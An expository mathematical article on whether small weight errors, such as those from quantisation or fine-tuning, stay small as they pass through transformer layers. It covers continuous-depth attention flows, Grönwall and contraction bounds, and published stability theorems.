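# Do small weight errors stay small? Long-horizon stability of transformer dynamics and the reliability of deployed models

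## A transformer described as a moving system

A transformer is a neural network that turns text into a list of vectors, changes those vectors step by step through a stack of layers, and computes a prediction from the result. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Each layer's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. These weights rarely stay exactly the same afterwards, because engineers store them at lower precision to save memory or train the finished model a little further on new data. Engineers usually hope that small changes to the weights will change the model's behaviour only slightly.

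We can examine that hope with dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of points that move under a fixed rule. If two copies of a model have slightly different weights and receive the same prompt, their vectors differ slightly after the first layer. Each later layer then applies slightly different weights to vectors that already differ. How far apart can the two sets of vectors drift, and does the limit, if there is one, depend on how long the process runs?

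### What one layer does

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding map assigns each token a vector with $d$ coordinates and mixes in information about the token's position. Each token has one vector at every layer, called its hidden state, and the path of the hidden states from the first layer to the last is the trajectory.

A layer does not replace a hidden state. It computes a change and adds it, which gives the residual update

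$$x(\ell+1) = x(\ell) + f(x(\ell), \theta(\ell)),$$

where $\ell$ counts layers and $\theta(\ell)$ stands for the weights of layer $\ell$. The change $f$ comes from two modules, self-attention and a feed-forward layer.

Self-attention is the only place where tokens affect one another. It has three learned matrices, called query, key and value ($Q$, $K$, $V$). For token $i$ the layer takes the inner product of $Qx_i$ with $Kx_j$ for every token $j$, which gives a score for each pair. A function called softmax exponentiates the scores and divides them by their sum, so that they become positive shares adding up to 1:

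$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta \langle Qx_i, Kx_j\rangle}}{\sum_k e^{\beta \langle Qx_i, Kx_k\rangle}}.$$

The output for token $i$ is the weighted average $\sum_j A_{ij} V x_j$. The weights are nearly equal when $\beta$ is near zero and concentrate almost entirely on the best-matching token when $\beta$ is large. Real models run several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

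The feed-forward layer processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's hidden state by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every coordinate, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

Normalisation keeps the numbers in a workable range. The common RMS version divides a vector by its length, up to a constant, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. The original 2017 transformer normalises after each residual addition (Post-LN). *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) notes that GPT and LLaMA models instead normalise the input to each module (Pre-LN).

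### From layers to a differential equation

Put a step size $h$ in front of the change:

$$x(\ell+1) = x(\ell) + h\, f(x(\ell), \theta(\ell)).$$

Now measure depth by $t = \ell h$ instead of by the layer number. Moving $x(\ell)$ to the left and dividing by $h$ gives

$$\frac{x(t+h) - x(t)}{h} = f(x(t), \theta(t)).$$

As $h$ shrinks and the number of layers grows as $T/h$, the total depth $T$ stays the same and the left side becomes a derivative. The stack of layers becomes the differential equation $\dot{x}(t) = f(x(t), \theta(t))$, called the continuous-depth model, with depth in the role of time. A residual layer is one step of size 1 of the forward Euler method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation on a computer.

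Sander, Ablin and colleagues (2021), in *Sinkformers*, applied this reading to attention. They dropped the feed-forward layers, gave every layer the same weights and studied the limit of infinite depth, citing GPT-3's 96 layers as a reason to consider that limit. Lu and colleagues (2020) had already described the transformer as a system of particles, with feed-forward layers included. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Clusters in Self-Attention Dynamics*, credit them as the first to treat tokens as interacting particles.

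A step size of 1 is not small, though, and the layered system can be unstable even when the differential equation is stable. For example, solutions of $\dot{x} = -3x$ shrink towards zero, and so do the differences between them. But an Euler step of size 1 turns $x$ into $x - 3x = -2x$, so the difference between any two solutions doubles in size at each layer.

*Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) examines when residual networks, the simpler architecture from which transformers take the residual update, follow a differential equation. If the weights are fixed in advance as a bounded function of depth, the nonlinearity is smooth and the starting states lie in a bounded region, then a network with $\ell$ layers and step $1/\ell$ follows the equation to any desired accuracy, provided $\ell$ is large enough. Trained networks are harder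 to analyse because training can give neighbouring layers very different weights. The convergence proofs reviewed in the paper require either optimal weights that vary smoothly with depth or a training penalty on weights that change too fast from layer to layer. Ordinary language-model training has no such penalty, so how closely real models follow the differential equation has to be measured.

### The attention flow

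The model behind most of the theorems comes from Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*. It keeps self-attention, adds normalisation to the setting of Sander and colleagues, and places every hidden state on the unit sphere, the set of vectors of length 1:

$$\dot{x}_i(t) = P_{x_i(t)} \left( \sum_{j=1}^{n} A_{ij}(t)\, V(t)\, x_j(t) \right), \qquad P_x = I - xx^{\top}.$$

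The bracket is the attention output from above, a pull on token $i$ from all $n$ tokens in proportion to their shares. The matrix $P_x$ removes the part of that pull that points along $x$, so the token stays on the sphere as it moves. For example, if $x = (1, 0)$ and the pull is $(0.3, 0.4)$, then the remaining pull is $(0, 0.4)$.

The projection is what Post-LN turns into when the steps are small. A layer that adds $h a$ to a unit vector $x$ and rescales the sum to length 1 produces

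$$\frac{x + ha}{\|x + ha\|} = x + h\,(a - \langle x, a\rangle x) + O(h^2) = x + h P_x a + O(h^2),$$

so to first order the token moves by exactly the projected amount. Without normalisation the picture changes completely: in their work on clusters, Geshkovski and colleagues found that the lengths of the hidden states typically grow exponentially with depth.

The attention flow simplifies the transformer in several ways. It sets the learned factors of RMS normalisation to 1. Geshkovski and colleagues justify this by reporting that in one trained model, ALBERT XLarge v2, these factors have a mean of 0.44 and a standard deviation of only 0.008, so they rescale all coordinates almost equally. For most of their theorems, they also set $Q$, $K$ and $V$ to the identity matrix at every depth. The equation has one attention head and no causal mask, the rule in GPT-type models that lets a token draw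 only on itself and the tokens before it. Rigollet writes that causal attention shows closely related phenomena.

The missing feed-forward layers are probably the model's largest gap. Geshkovski and colleagues write down the full equation with these layers included and call them critically important in applications, but say that analyzing it is beyond their current methods. The omission is especially a problem for studying weight errors. In the common layout, attention has four $d \times d$ matrices per layer (query, key, value and output) and the feed-forward layer has two matrices of size $d \times 4d$, so the model leaves out two thirds of the block's weights.

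*Multi-Headed Transformer Architectures as Time-dependent Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (Massucco, Del Grande and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an equation that is closer to real architectures, with many heads and weights that may differ across heads and layers. However, its main theory covers softmax attention only when $V = Q^{\top}K$. Trained models do not satisfy that relation, and even if one did, rounding the three matrices separately would generally break it.

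### A distribution in place of a list

In the attention flow a token feels the others only through a sum over all of them. The order of the list therefore has no effect, beyond the position information that each vector already carries. One can replace the list by a distribution $\mu_t$ that puts a mass of $1/n$ at each hidden state, and ask how the distribution moves. The answer is the continuity equation

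$$\partial_t \mu_t + \operatorname{div}(\mu_t\, \mathcal{X}[\mu_t]) = 0,$$

where $\mathcal{X}[\mu](x)$ is the velocity that attention gives to a token at $x$ when the whole population has distribution $\mu$. In words, mass travels with that velocity, and none appears or disappears. Sander and colleagues wrote this equation for attention without normalisation, and Geshkovski and colleagues moved it to the sphere. Physicists call such a description mean-field, because each particle responds to the population as a whole.

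For a finite prompt, the equation is exactly the attention flow in other notation. It also applies to a smooth distribution, which stands for infinitely many tokens but may approximate a finite prompt poorly. Geshkovski and colleagues note that if $n$ tokens are drawn at random from a smooth distribution on the sphere, the gap between the tokens' distribution and the smooth one shrinks only like $n^{-1/(d-1)}$. For 1,024 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, that factor is about 0.998, so 1,024 tokens barely reduce the gap.

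Mathematicians measure such gaps with the Wasserstein distance. If the two distributions are piles of sand of equal mass, $W_1$ is the smallest average distance the sand must travel to reshape one pile into the other, and $W_2$ is the smallest root mean square distance. For two lists of $n$ tokens, we find these distances by pairing each token in one list with a different token in the other so that the average or root mean square distance between paired tokens is as small as possible.

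That averaging can hide errors. If two tokens swap places, the Wasserstein distance is zero, although both hidden states have changed. A large error in a single token also adds very little to the distance. Suppose that in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, only the last hidden state differs between the two copies, and the two versions of it lie on opposite sides of the sphere, at distance 2. Then $W_1$ is at most 0.002. A language model normally computes its next-token prediction from that last hidden state, so a small Wasserstein distance does not by itself guarantee that the prediction stays close to the original. A bound on each token separately would be more useful, and some of the proofs establish one as an intermediate step.

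### What differs, and for how long

An error needs room to build up, and the horizon is the amount of room it has. Three units are in use.

Layers are the most direct. A prompt passes once through the stack, 96 layers in the case of GPT-3, and then the trajectory ends.

Some models apply the same block of weights repeatedly, so their horizon is the number of times the block is applied. ALBERT uses a single set of attention weights for all its layers, which let Geshkovski and colleagues run it for 48 layers instead of its normal 24. Theorems about what happens as $t$ goes to infinity, such as those on the eventual clustering of tokens, apply most naturally to these models, because a model with different weights in each layer has none to apply after its last layer.

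The number of generated tokens is a different kind of horizon. After the last layer, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In the loop Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe, a decoding rule then picks one token, the embedding map turns it into a vector, and the computation starts again from the first layer with the longer text. Two slightly different copies of the model begin the next round with the same text if they pick the same token, but otherwise their inputs differ by at least one token from then on. Generating a thousand tokens therefore takes a thousand runs through the stack with a discrete choice between consecutive runs, and the differential equation describes only what happens inside a run.

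A difference between two trajectories can also enter through the prompt, the weights, or the arithmetic. If the prompts differ, for instance by a misspelling, the trajectories start from different points but obey the same equation. If the weights differ, the trajectories start from the same point but obey different equations. If only the arithmetic differs, the weights and prompt are the same, but each operation is rounded slightly differently, which introduces a small new error at every step. The weight error is the difference $\theta - \theta'$ between two sets of weights, and its size depends on the choice of norm. An error spread thinly over a million entries can be tiny when measured by its largest entry but considerable when measured by the sum of squares.

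The best-developed theorems concern changes to the prompt. Geshkovski and colleagues give a classical estimate that the $W_1$ distance between two token distributions grows at most exponentially in $t$. Massucco and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for their many-headed model on a finite interval $[0, T]$. *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers* (2026) proves existence, uniqueness and similar stability for the tokens, again with the weight distribution fixed.

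Fewer results cover changes to the weights. Massucco and colleagues show that when perturbed weights converge to the original ones, in a suitable sense, the token distributions also converge on $[0, T]$. The theorem gives no rate, so it does not bound the effect of a weight error of a given size. *Quantifying Concentration Phenomena of Mean-Field Transformers in the Low-Temperature Regime* (2026) estimates the $W_2$ distance, also on $[0, T]$, between the flow with a finite $\beta$ and its limit as $\beta$ goes to infinity. Because $\beta$ multiplies the scores, changing it has the same effect as rescaling $Q$, so this result does cover a change to the model, but a large one. None of these theorems deals with rounding during the computation or with a horizon measured in generated tokens.

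### Four meanings of "stable"

Authors use "stable" for properties that do not imply one another. Let $x_i(t)$ and $y_i(t)$ be the hidden states of token $i$ in two copies of a model that receive the same prompt. Let $\varepsilon$ be the size of the weight error in a stated norm, and let $D(t)$ be the largest distance $\|x_i(t) - y_i(t)\|$ over all tokens.

- Bounded states: there is a number $R$ such that $\|x_i(t)\| \le R$ for every token and every $t$. This is a property of one model on its own, with no second copy involved.
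- Bounded differences: for every horizon $T$ there is a constant $C(T)$ such that $D(t) \le C(T)\,\varepsilon$ for all $t$ up to $T$. The constant may grow with $T$, and it may grow exponentially.
- A bound uniform in time: $D(t) \le C\varepsilon$ with one and the same constant $C$ at every $t$, however large.
- Unchanged output: both copies pick the same next token, or, over a horizon of generated tokens, write the same text. When the decoding rule involves chance, the comparison only makes sense if both copies use the same random draws.

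## How a weight error grows over a fixed number of layers

Under weak assumptions, the distance between two copies of a model over a fixed horizon $T$ is at most $C(T)\,\varepsilon$, and the proof takes a few lines. It is harder to determine whether $C(T)$ is small enough for the bound to be useful. The horizon here is always depth, counted in layers or as $t$ in the continuous-depth model.

### The basic bound

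Let $X(t)$ be the full list of hidden states in the original model and $Y(t)$ the list in the copy, so that $\dot X = f(X,\theta)$ and $\dot Y = f(Y,\theta')$. Both copies start from the same prompt, so the largest distance between corresponding tokens, $D(t)$, is zero at $t=0$. It can grow no faster than the difference between the two velocities. Adding and subtracting $f(Y,\theta)$ splits that difference in two:

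$$f(X,\theta) - f(Y,\theta') = \big[f(X,\theta) - f(Y,\theta)\big] + \big[f(Y,\theta) - f(Y,\theta')\big].$$

The first bracket has the same weights but different states, and the second has the same state but different weights. Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of $f$ in the state, which is the largest factor by which a difference in states can become a difference in velocities, and let $M$ be the corresponding constant for the weights. Then

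$$D'(t) \le L\,D(t) + M\varepsilon.$$

The term $M\varepsilon$ is the new error that the wrong weights add at every depth, even where the two copies agree. The term $L\,D(t)$ accounts for earlier error, because once the copies have drifted apart, even identical weights would move them differently.

To solve the inequality, multiply both sides by $e^{-Lt}$ and collect the terms in $D$ on the left, where they form the derivative of $e^{-Lt}D(t)$. Integrating from 0 to $t$ and multiplying by $e^{Lt}$ gives the Grönwall bound

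$$D(t) \le \frac{M\varepsilon}{L}\left(e^{Lt} - 1\right).$$

While $Lt$ is small, the bound is close to $M\varepsilon t$, so the new errors add up. Once $Lt$ exceeds 1, growth of the existing error dominates and the bound grows exponentially.

With $L = M = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound is 0.0017 at $t=1$, 0.147 at $t=5$ and 22 at $t=10$. Two points on the unit sphere are never more than 2 apart, so for normalised hidden states the bound no longer limits the error once $e^t - 1$ exceeds 2,000, at $t = \ln 2001 \approx 7.6$.

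The usable depth depends much more on how strongly the model amplifies differences than on the precision of its weights. Cutting $\varepsilon$ to 0.0001 moves the end point of this range from 7.6 to 9.9, and every further factor of ten adds another 2.3. Halving $L$ at the original $\varepsilon$ moves it from 7.6 to 13.8.

### Errors in the query, key and value matrices

We can calculate both constants for the attention flow. Let $\bar x_i = \sum_j A_{ij}x_j$ be the average of the tokens that token $i$ attends to, so that the attention output is $V\bar x_i$. An error $\Delta V$ in the value matrix does not affect the attention shares $A_{ij}$, so it changes this output by exactly $\Delta V\,\bar x_i$. Because the tokens lie on the unit sphere, $\bar x_i$ has length at most 1, and the change is at most $\|\Delta V\|$ for any $\beta$, where the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which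 it stretches a vector.

An error in the query matrix acts through the scores instead. It changes the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ by $\beta\langle \Delta Q\,x_i, Kx_j\rangle$. Softmax responds only to differences between scores, because a number added to all of them cancels in the division. To first order, the output changes by

$$\beta\, V C_i K^{\top} \Delta Q\, x_i, \qquad C_i = \sum_j A_{ij}(x_j - \bar x_i)(x_j - \bar x_i)^{\top}.$$

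The matrix $C_i$ measures how spread out the attended tokens are. A key error similarly gives the change $\beta\, V C_i\, \Delta K^{\top} Q\, x_i$. Since $\|C_i\| \le 1 - \|\bar x_i\|^2$ on the sphere, the changes from the query and key errors are at most $\beta\|V\|\|K\|\|\Delta Q\|$ and $\beta\|V\|\|Q\|\|\Delta K\|$, respectively.

Query and key errors therefore have almost no effect when the attended tokens nearly coincide, or when one token receives nearly all the attention. Value errors have their full effect in these cases, because $\bar x_i$ then has length close to 1.

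For example, let $Q = K = V = I$ and let the token $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ attend to $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, ignoring its attention to itself. The two scores are equal, so each share is one half. Adding the error $0.1\cdot\mathrm{diag}(1,-1)$ to $V$ moves the output by 0.071 for any $\beta$. Adding it to $Q$ instead moves the output by 0.050 if $\beta = 1$, but by 0.43 if $\beta = 10$, because the share on $(1,0)$ rises from 0.50 to 0.80. So the same rounding error can change the output less in the query matrix than in the value matrix, or about six times as much, depending on how sharply the head selects.

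The state constant $L$ follows from a similar calculation, which gives

$$L \le \|V\|\left(2 + 2\beta\|K^{\top}Q\|\right).$$

One $\|V\|$ term comes from the motion of the tokens in the average, and another comes from the projection onto the sphere. The term with $\beta$ comes from the scores, which change when either token in a pair moves. With identity matrices and $\beta = 1$, $L \le 4$. For a value error of size 0.001, the bound stops being informative at $t \approx 2.2$, or about two layers if each layer is a step of size 1.

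Park, Clarkson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaner Transformers Can Easily Learn to Cluster*, derive a constant of this kind for a one-layer transformer trained to sort points into $k$ clusters. Its attention scores are negative squared distances $-\|Qx - Ky\|^2$, multiplied by $\gamma/\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{emb}}}$, where $\gamma$ plays the role of $\beta$ and $d_{\mathrm{emb}}$ is the number of coordinates per token. Unlike ordinary attention scores, these include the terms $\|Qx\|^2$, which is the same for every key and cancels in softmax, and $\|Ky\|^2$, which varies by key and does not cancel. Unlike an error in $Q$, an error in $K$ therefore also changes the attention weights through its own squared term.

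Park and colleagues prove that, for points in the unit cube and bounded weights, the training loss is Lipschitz in all the weights together. Their constant contains the factor $\exp(\gamma d_E/\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{emb}}})$, where $d_E$ is the largest squared length of an embedded cluster centre. In their compact embedding $d_E$ equals $d_{\mathrm{emb}}$, so at $\gamma = 1$ the factor is $e^{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{emb}}}}$, which is about 14 for 7 coordinates and 371 for 35, and would be $e^{64}$ for 4,096.

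The experiments agree with the theorem on which embedding is better. A one-hot embedding, which has the smaller constant, trained faster on 4-dimensional points, and the gap closed at 32 dimensions, as the formula suggests. But training ran smoothly at 32 dimensions without gradient clipping, a common safeguard against oversized updates, even though the exponential factor was much larger there. The constant therefore didn't give a realistic idea of how sensitive the two designs were.

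### A product of layer factors

In a real stack the error grows in jumps. A residual layer passes the old state on and adds a change to it, so it can enlarge an existing difference by a factor of at most $1 + L_\ell$, and its own weight error $\varepsilon_\ell$ adds at most $M_\ell\varepsilon_\ell$. Over $N$ layers this gives

$$D_N \le \sum_{\ell=1}^{N} M_\ell\,\varepsilon_\ell \prod_{k=\ell+1}^{N}(1 + L_k).$$

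The error introduced at each layer is multiplied by the factors of all later layers. If every $L_\ell$ and $M_\ell$ is 1 and every $\varepsilon_\ell$ is 0.001, the sum is $0.001\,(2^N - 1)$, which is 0.031 after 5 layers, 1.02 after 10 and more than 2 after 11. Half of the total after 10 layers comes from the first layer and only 0.001 from the last, so in the worst case precision matters most in the early layers.

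Li, Ildiz and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Algorithms*, prove a bound with this product structure for a changed prompt. They study in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt, and ask how much the answer changes if one example changes. Their transformer has attention and feed-forward layers but no residual connections or normalisation. The inputs have length at most 1, the value and feed-forward matrices have norm at most 1, and the combined query-key matrix has norm at most $\Gamma/2$. For a prompt with $m-1$ examples and a final question, the answer of an $N$-layer model changes by at most

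$$\frac{2}{2m-1}\Big((1+\Gamma)\,e^{\Gamma}\Big)^{N}.$$

The fraction in front appears because one example is a small part of a long prompt, so its effect is diluted. A weight error is not diluted this way because it affects every token at once.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the bound grows exponentially with depth, but argue that this is not prohibitive because variants of GPT-2 and BERT have only 12 to 48 layers. The strength of this argument depends on $\Gamma$. With $\Gamma = 1$, the bound grows by a factor of 5.4 per layer. For $m = 1{,}000$, it is 0.87 after 4 layers and about 670,000 after 12. Two answers can differ by at most 2 under these assumptions, so the 12-layer bound is uninformative.

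With $\Gamma = 0.1$, the bound after 12 layers is a useful 0.01, but all scores then lie between $-0.05$ and $0.05$, so no token can receive more than about 1.1 times the attention of any other. Such attention does little more than average the prompt, and the bound still reaches about 12 after 48 layers. Some dependence on $\Gamma$ is unavoidable, because the paper shows that stability can fail once $\Gamma$ grows like the logarithm of $m$, which is roughly the score advantage a token needs to receive a large share of the attention among $m$ others.

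Repeated passes through a single block carry old error forward too. Park and colleagues took layers trained to do one step of clustering and applied them 20 times in a row. The clustering got worse after the first step. When they kept only the new cluster centres after each pass and rebuilt the rest of the embedding from scratch, the results kept improving and, with both cluster-index embeddings, beat the standard algorithm. Discarding part of the carried state was the only change, and it was enough to turn divergence into improvement, although the experiment did not isolate a weight error and the layers had not been trained on their own raw output.

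### Theorems for changed prompts

When only the prompt differs, the fresh-error term is zero and the Grönwall argument gives $D(t) \le D(0)\,e^{Lt}$. The published theorems differ mainly in how they ensure that $L$ is finite.

Castin, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Perspective on the Dynamics of Deep Transformers*, prove that if all the tokens in two distributions start within distance $R_0$ of the origin, the $W_2$ distance between the distributions at depth $t$ is at most a constant $C(t, R_0)$ times its initial value. The theorem allows the weights to vary with depth and covers multi-head attention, masked attention and several variants of softmax, but not feed-forward layers or normalisation.

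Without normalisation, the constant can become enormous. For tokens of length up to $R$, the calculation above gives $L \le \|V\|(1 + 2\beta\|K^{\top}Q\|R^2)$, and token lengths can grow like $e^{\|V\|t}$. A direct Grönwall argument therefore gives a bound with an exponential inside the exponent. With all norms, $\beta$ and $R_0$ equal to 1, the bound on amplification is about 1,600 at $t = 1$ and $10^{24}$ at $t = 2$.

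If token vectors in the starting distribution can be arbitrarily long, the effect of a weight error may be unbounded even at finite depth. Castin and colleagues show that for $Q = K = I$ and $V = vI$, a Gaussian cloud of tokens centred at zero remains Gaussian. If its variance starts at 1 in every direction, the variance at depth $t$ is $1/(1 - 2vt)$. For $v = 0.1$, the variance becomes infinite at $t = 5$. Raising $v$ by one per cent to 0.101 makes it infinite at $t \approx 4.95$, where the variance for $v = 0.1$ is only about 101.

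*Stability of Measure-to-Measure Transformers on Sub-Gaussian Data* (Cole, Nelsen and Furuya, 2026) proves an intermediate result for transformers with fixed weights and no normalisation. Token vectors can be arbitrarily long, provided that long ones are about as rare as under a Gaussian distribution. Under these conditions the output is Hölder continuous in the prompt, meaning that a difference $\delta$ between prompts changes the output by at most a constant times $\delta^{\gamma}$. An exponent below 1 makes this much weaker than a Lipschitz bound. If $\gamma$ were 1/2, for example, the bound for an input difference of 0.0001 would be 0.01 times the constant.

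Language models have a finite vocabulary and a finite number of positions, so their input vectors have a maximum norm and the theorems for bounded inputs apply. The constant in those theorems still depends on that maximum.

Massucco and colleagues prove their exponential bound for prompts on the sphere, where lengths cannot grow. The distance between two prompts at time $t$ is at most $C_1 e^{C_2 t}$ times their initial distance. They first show that the difference between two tokens' velocities is at most a constant times the distance between the tokens plus the $W_2$ distance between the two populations, and then apply Grönwall's inequality.

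### Theorems for changed weights

The weight theorem of Massucco and colleagues gives convergence up to a fixed depth $T$, but no rate. The weights in their model follow a random process in depth, and the theorem requires both the weight distributions and the coefficients of that process to converge to the originals as $\varepsilon \to 0$.

The proof uses compactness. The tokens' speed has a bound that does not depend on $\varepsilon$, so any sequence of perturbed flows has a subsequence that converges to a limit. An energy identity then shows that this limit solves the original equation. The proof does not estimate the distance between a perturbed flow and the original, so it gives no convergence rate.

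Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Chaos in Contextual Flow Maps*, do prove a rate. They follow one distinguished token $x_s$, such as the last token of a prompt, as it moves among the others from depth $s = 0$ to $s = 1$. If two models start from the same prompt, then

$$|x_s - \tilde x_s| \le C \int_0^1 |\theta(r) - \tilde\theta(r)|\, dr \qquad \text{for every } s \in [0,1].$$

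The error is linear in the weight difference, and the theorem controls the hidden state from which the model predicts the next token, which a Wasserstein bound alone would not do. The result covers self-attention and feed-forward layers. It assumes that the inputs lie within a radius $R$, that the weights of every layer have norm at most $B$, and that the weights change gradually with depth. Trained transformers may violate the last condition, but the Grönwall step does not use it.

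The constant $C$ does not depend on the embedding dimension or the number of parameters, which improves on bounds that get worse as models get wider, but $C$ can still be large. In the proof, the error grows at a rate of up to $2L_0$, where $L_0$ is the Lipschitz constant of the velocity, because each token's velocity depends on both its own displacement and that of the population. Solving the resulting inequality gives $C = L_0 e^{2L_0}$, which is about $5\times10^9$ for $L_0 = 10$.

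The number of parameters also matters because the theorem measures a layer's weight error by the square root of the sum of squared errors over all entries. With $d = 4096$, the common layout has about 200 million weights per layer. If each is off by 0.0001, the norm of the error is about 1.4. The weight bound $B$ uses the same norm, so it is also usually larger for wider models.

Chen and colleagues point out that the fixed horizon of 1 prevents exponential blow-up. For a real stack, that horizon is partly a choice of units. Rescaling 96 layers of step size 1 to the interval from 0 to 1 makes the velocity and $L_0$ 96 times larger, so the exponent stays the same. The theorem is useful for deep models only if each layer's change shrinks as the number of layers grows.

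The same paper gives a more encouraging result on using smooth distributions in place of finite prompts. In high dimensions, the gap between 1,024 random tokens and the distribution they come from barely shrinks, but the error in the distinguished token still falls like $n^{-1/2}$ in the number of tokens $n$, whatever the dimension. For 1,024 tokens, that is a factor of about 0.03.

### Weights that shrink with depth

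Massucco and colleagues suggest a way to remove depth from the exponent of their prompt theorem. When the interaction between two tokens depends only on $\langle x, By\rangle$ with $B = Q^{\top}K$, they replace the exponent $C_2 t$ with a constant times $\|B\|^2$ accumulated over the layers. If the weights of layer $\ell$ are scaled by $1/\ell$, this total is at most a constant times $\sum 1/\ell^2$, which converges to $\pi^2/6 \approx 1.64$. The exponent therefore stays bounded however many layers the model has. They take this as theoretical support for weight decay and other methods that keep weights small.

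The drawback is that later layers move tokens very little. In the model, $V$ equals $B$, so the factor $1/\ell$ also limits how far layer $\ell$ can move a token. Layer 96 can move it only 1/96 as far as layer 1 can. Layers 49 to 96 together can move it about 0.69 times as far as layer 1 alone, and they account for less than one per cent of the sum in the exponent. Such a stack is stable largely because most of its layers are weak, and nothing in ordinary training gives weights this pattern.

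The exponent also appears to need a term linear in $\|B\|$. With $V = K^{\top}Q = B$ and $\beta = 1$, the estimate for $L$ above becomes $2\|B\| + 2\|B\|^2$, and the linear term is the larger one when the weights are small. If $\|B\|$ decreases like $1/\ell$ with layer number $\ell$, the sum of the linear term over layers does not converge.

For example, let $B = I/\ell$, and place a large crowd of tokens at one pole of the sphere and a single token a tiny distance $\eta$ from the opposite pole. The crowd pulls the single token with a strength of about $\eta/\ell$, so layer $\ell$ multiplies $\eta$ by about $1 + 1/\ell$. Over $N$ layers these factors multiply to $N + 1$. In a second copy that starts with the single token exactly at the opposite pole, that token never moves, so after 96 layers the difference between the copies is about 97 times what it was at the start. The scaling is still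 a large improvement, because the difference grows roughly in proportion to depth instead of exponentially.

### Why a worst-case bound is not a prediction

The one-dimensional models $\dot x = x + \theta$ and $\dot x = -x + \theta$ both have $L = M = 1$, so they have the same Grönwall bound. Suppose two copies of each model start at zero, one with $\theta = 0$ and the other with $\theta = 0.001$. In the first model, the difference between the copies at $t = 10$ is about 22, equal to the bound. In the second, it never exceeds 0.001 because the dynamics keep pulling the copies together, a property called contraction. The constant $L$ measures how strongly a model responds to a difference, but not whether the response enlarges or shrinks it. No better bound is possible from $L$ and $M$ alone, but for the second model at $t = 10$ the bound is too large by a factor of about 22,000.

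The proof can further overestimate the total error because it adds the size of each new error to the size of the old one, as if both always pointed in the same direction. If 96 layers each contributed an error of the same size in an independent random direction, and nothing amplified them, the total would typically be about 10 times a single error instead of 96 times. The proof also uses the largest possible amplification at every depth, although the trajectory may never reach the states where it occurs. Actual growth rates therefore have to be measured on trained models.

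One alternative is to bound the average effect of random weight noise. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, add independent Gaussian noise $\xi$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight of a model that fits its training data perfectly. Expand the loss $\mathcal{L}$ around the original weights. The first-order term vanishes, and in the second-order term the products of different noise components average to zero. What remains is

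$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta + \xi)\big] = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}\big(\nabla^2 \mathcal{L}(\theta)\big) + \text{remainder}.$$

The trace adds up the curvature of the loss over all weights. For small noise, the average increase in loss is therefore proportional to $\sigma^2$, so halving the noise cuts it to a quarter. This result describes the loss after one pass through a small model and does not track the error from layer to layer.

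Lintilhac and Shaikh calculate the trace for a small transformer they built by hand to compute functions of yes/no inputs. The transformer has two attention layers, one feed-forward layer and no normalisation. If the function is a sum of $\omega$ parts that each depend on $q$ inputs, the trace is at most of order $\omega q^3$, however long the input is. Trained models that computed the same functions had a trace about a hundred times smaller than the hand-built model's.

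The proven bound on the remainder is still a worst-case bound. The paper uses the noise bound to guarantee how well a trained model will do on new data. In one example, with 20 inputs and ten parts of two inputs each, this guarantee is already meaningful with 8,192 training examples if the remainder is measured on the hand-built model. With the proven bound on the remainder, it requires about 2 billion. Each calculation uses the noise level that gives it the best guarantee, but both use the same hand-built model, so the 240,000-fold difference comes from the proof technique.

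## When the error stays bounded at every depth

The Grönwall bound grows with depth because it assumes that the dynamics enlarge every existing error as fast as the Lipschitz constant allows. Some dynamics shrink errors instead, and then the effect of a persistent weight error can stay below a fixed bound at any depth. The proof is short, but it is much harder to tell whether attention shrinks errors. A model that shrank them everywhere would gradually lose the information in its prompt.

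### Contraction

Suppose there is a number $c > 0$ such that, for any two states $X$ and $Y$ under the same weights,

$$\langle f(X,\theta) - f(Y,\theta),\, X - Y\rangle \le -c\,\|X - Y\|^2.$$

This is a one-sided Lipschitz condition with constant $-c$. Unlike $L$, the inner product depends on the direction of the difference in velocities, and when it is negative, the states move closer together. Of the two one-dimensional models compared earlier, $\dot x = -x + \theta$ satisfies the condition with $c = 1$, and $\dot x = x + \theta$ fails it for every positive $c$.

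Now give the second copy the weights $\theta'$ and let $e(t)$ be the Euclidean distance between the two full lists of hidden states. Splitting the difference in velocities as in the Grönwall argument gives

$$\tfrac12 \tfrac{d}{dt} e^2 \le -c\,e^2 + M\varepsilon\, e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e' \le -c\,e + M\varepsilon.$$

Both copies start from the same prompt, so $e(0) = 0$ and

$$e(t) \le \frac{M\varepsilon}{c}\left(1 - e^{-ct}\right) \le \frac{M\varepsilon}{c} \qquad \text{for every } t.$$

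New error enters at a rate of at most $M\varepsilon$, while old error decays at a rate of at least $c$ times its size. These two rates balance when the error reaches $M\varepsilon/c$, so it can't grow past that size.

With $M = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $c = 1$, the error never exceeds 0.001, whereas the Grönwall bound with $L = 1$ had reached 22 at $t = 10$. The new bound is inversely proportional to $c$, so weaker contraction with $c = 0.1$ raises it to 0.01. Making the weights ten times more accurate lowers this bound tenfold at every depth, while under the Grönwall bound it added only 2.3 units of usable depth.

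However, the value of $M$ depends on the norm. A weight error moves all $n$ tokens, so $M$ measured on the whole list can be up to $\sqrt n$ times its value for a single token, or about 32 times for a prompt of 1,000 tokens.

### The same idea in control theory

Control engineers treat a disturbance as an input to the system and ask how far it can push the state. A system is input-to-state stable if the size of its state never exceeds the sum of two terms. The first depends on the starting state and decays with time. The second depends only on the largest input so far and is zero when there is no input.

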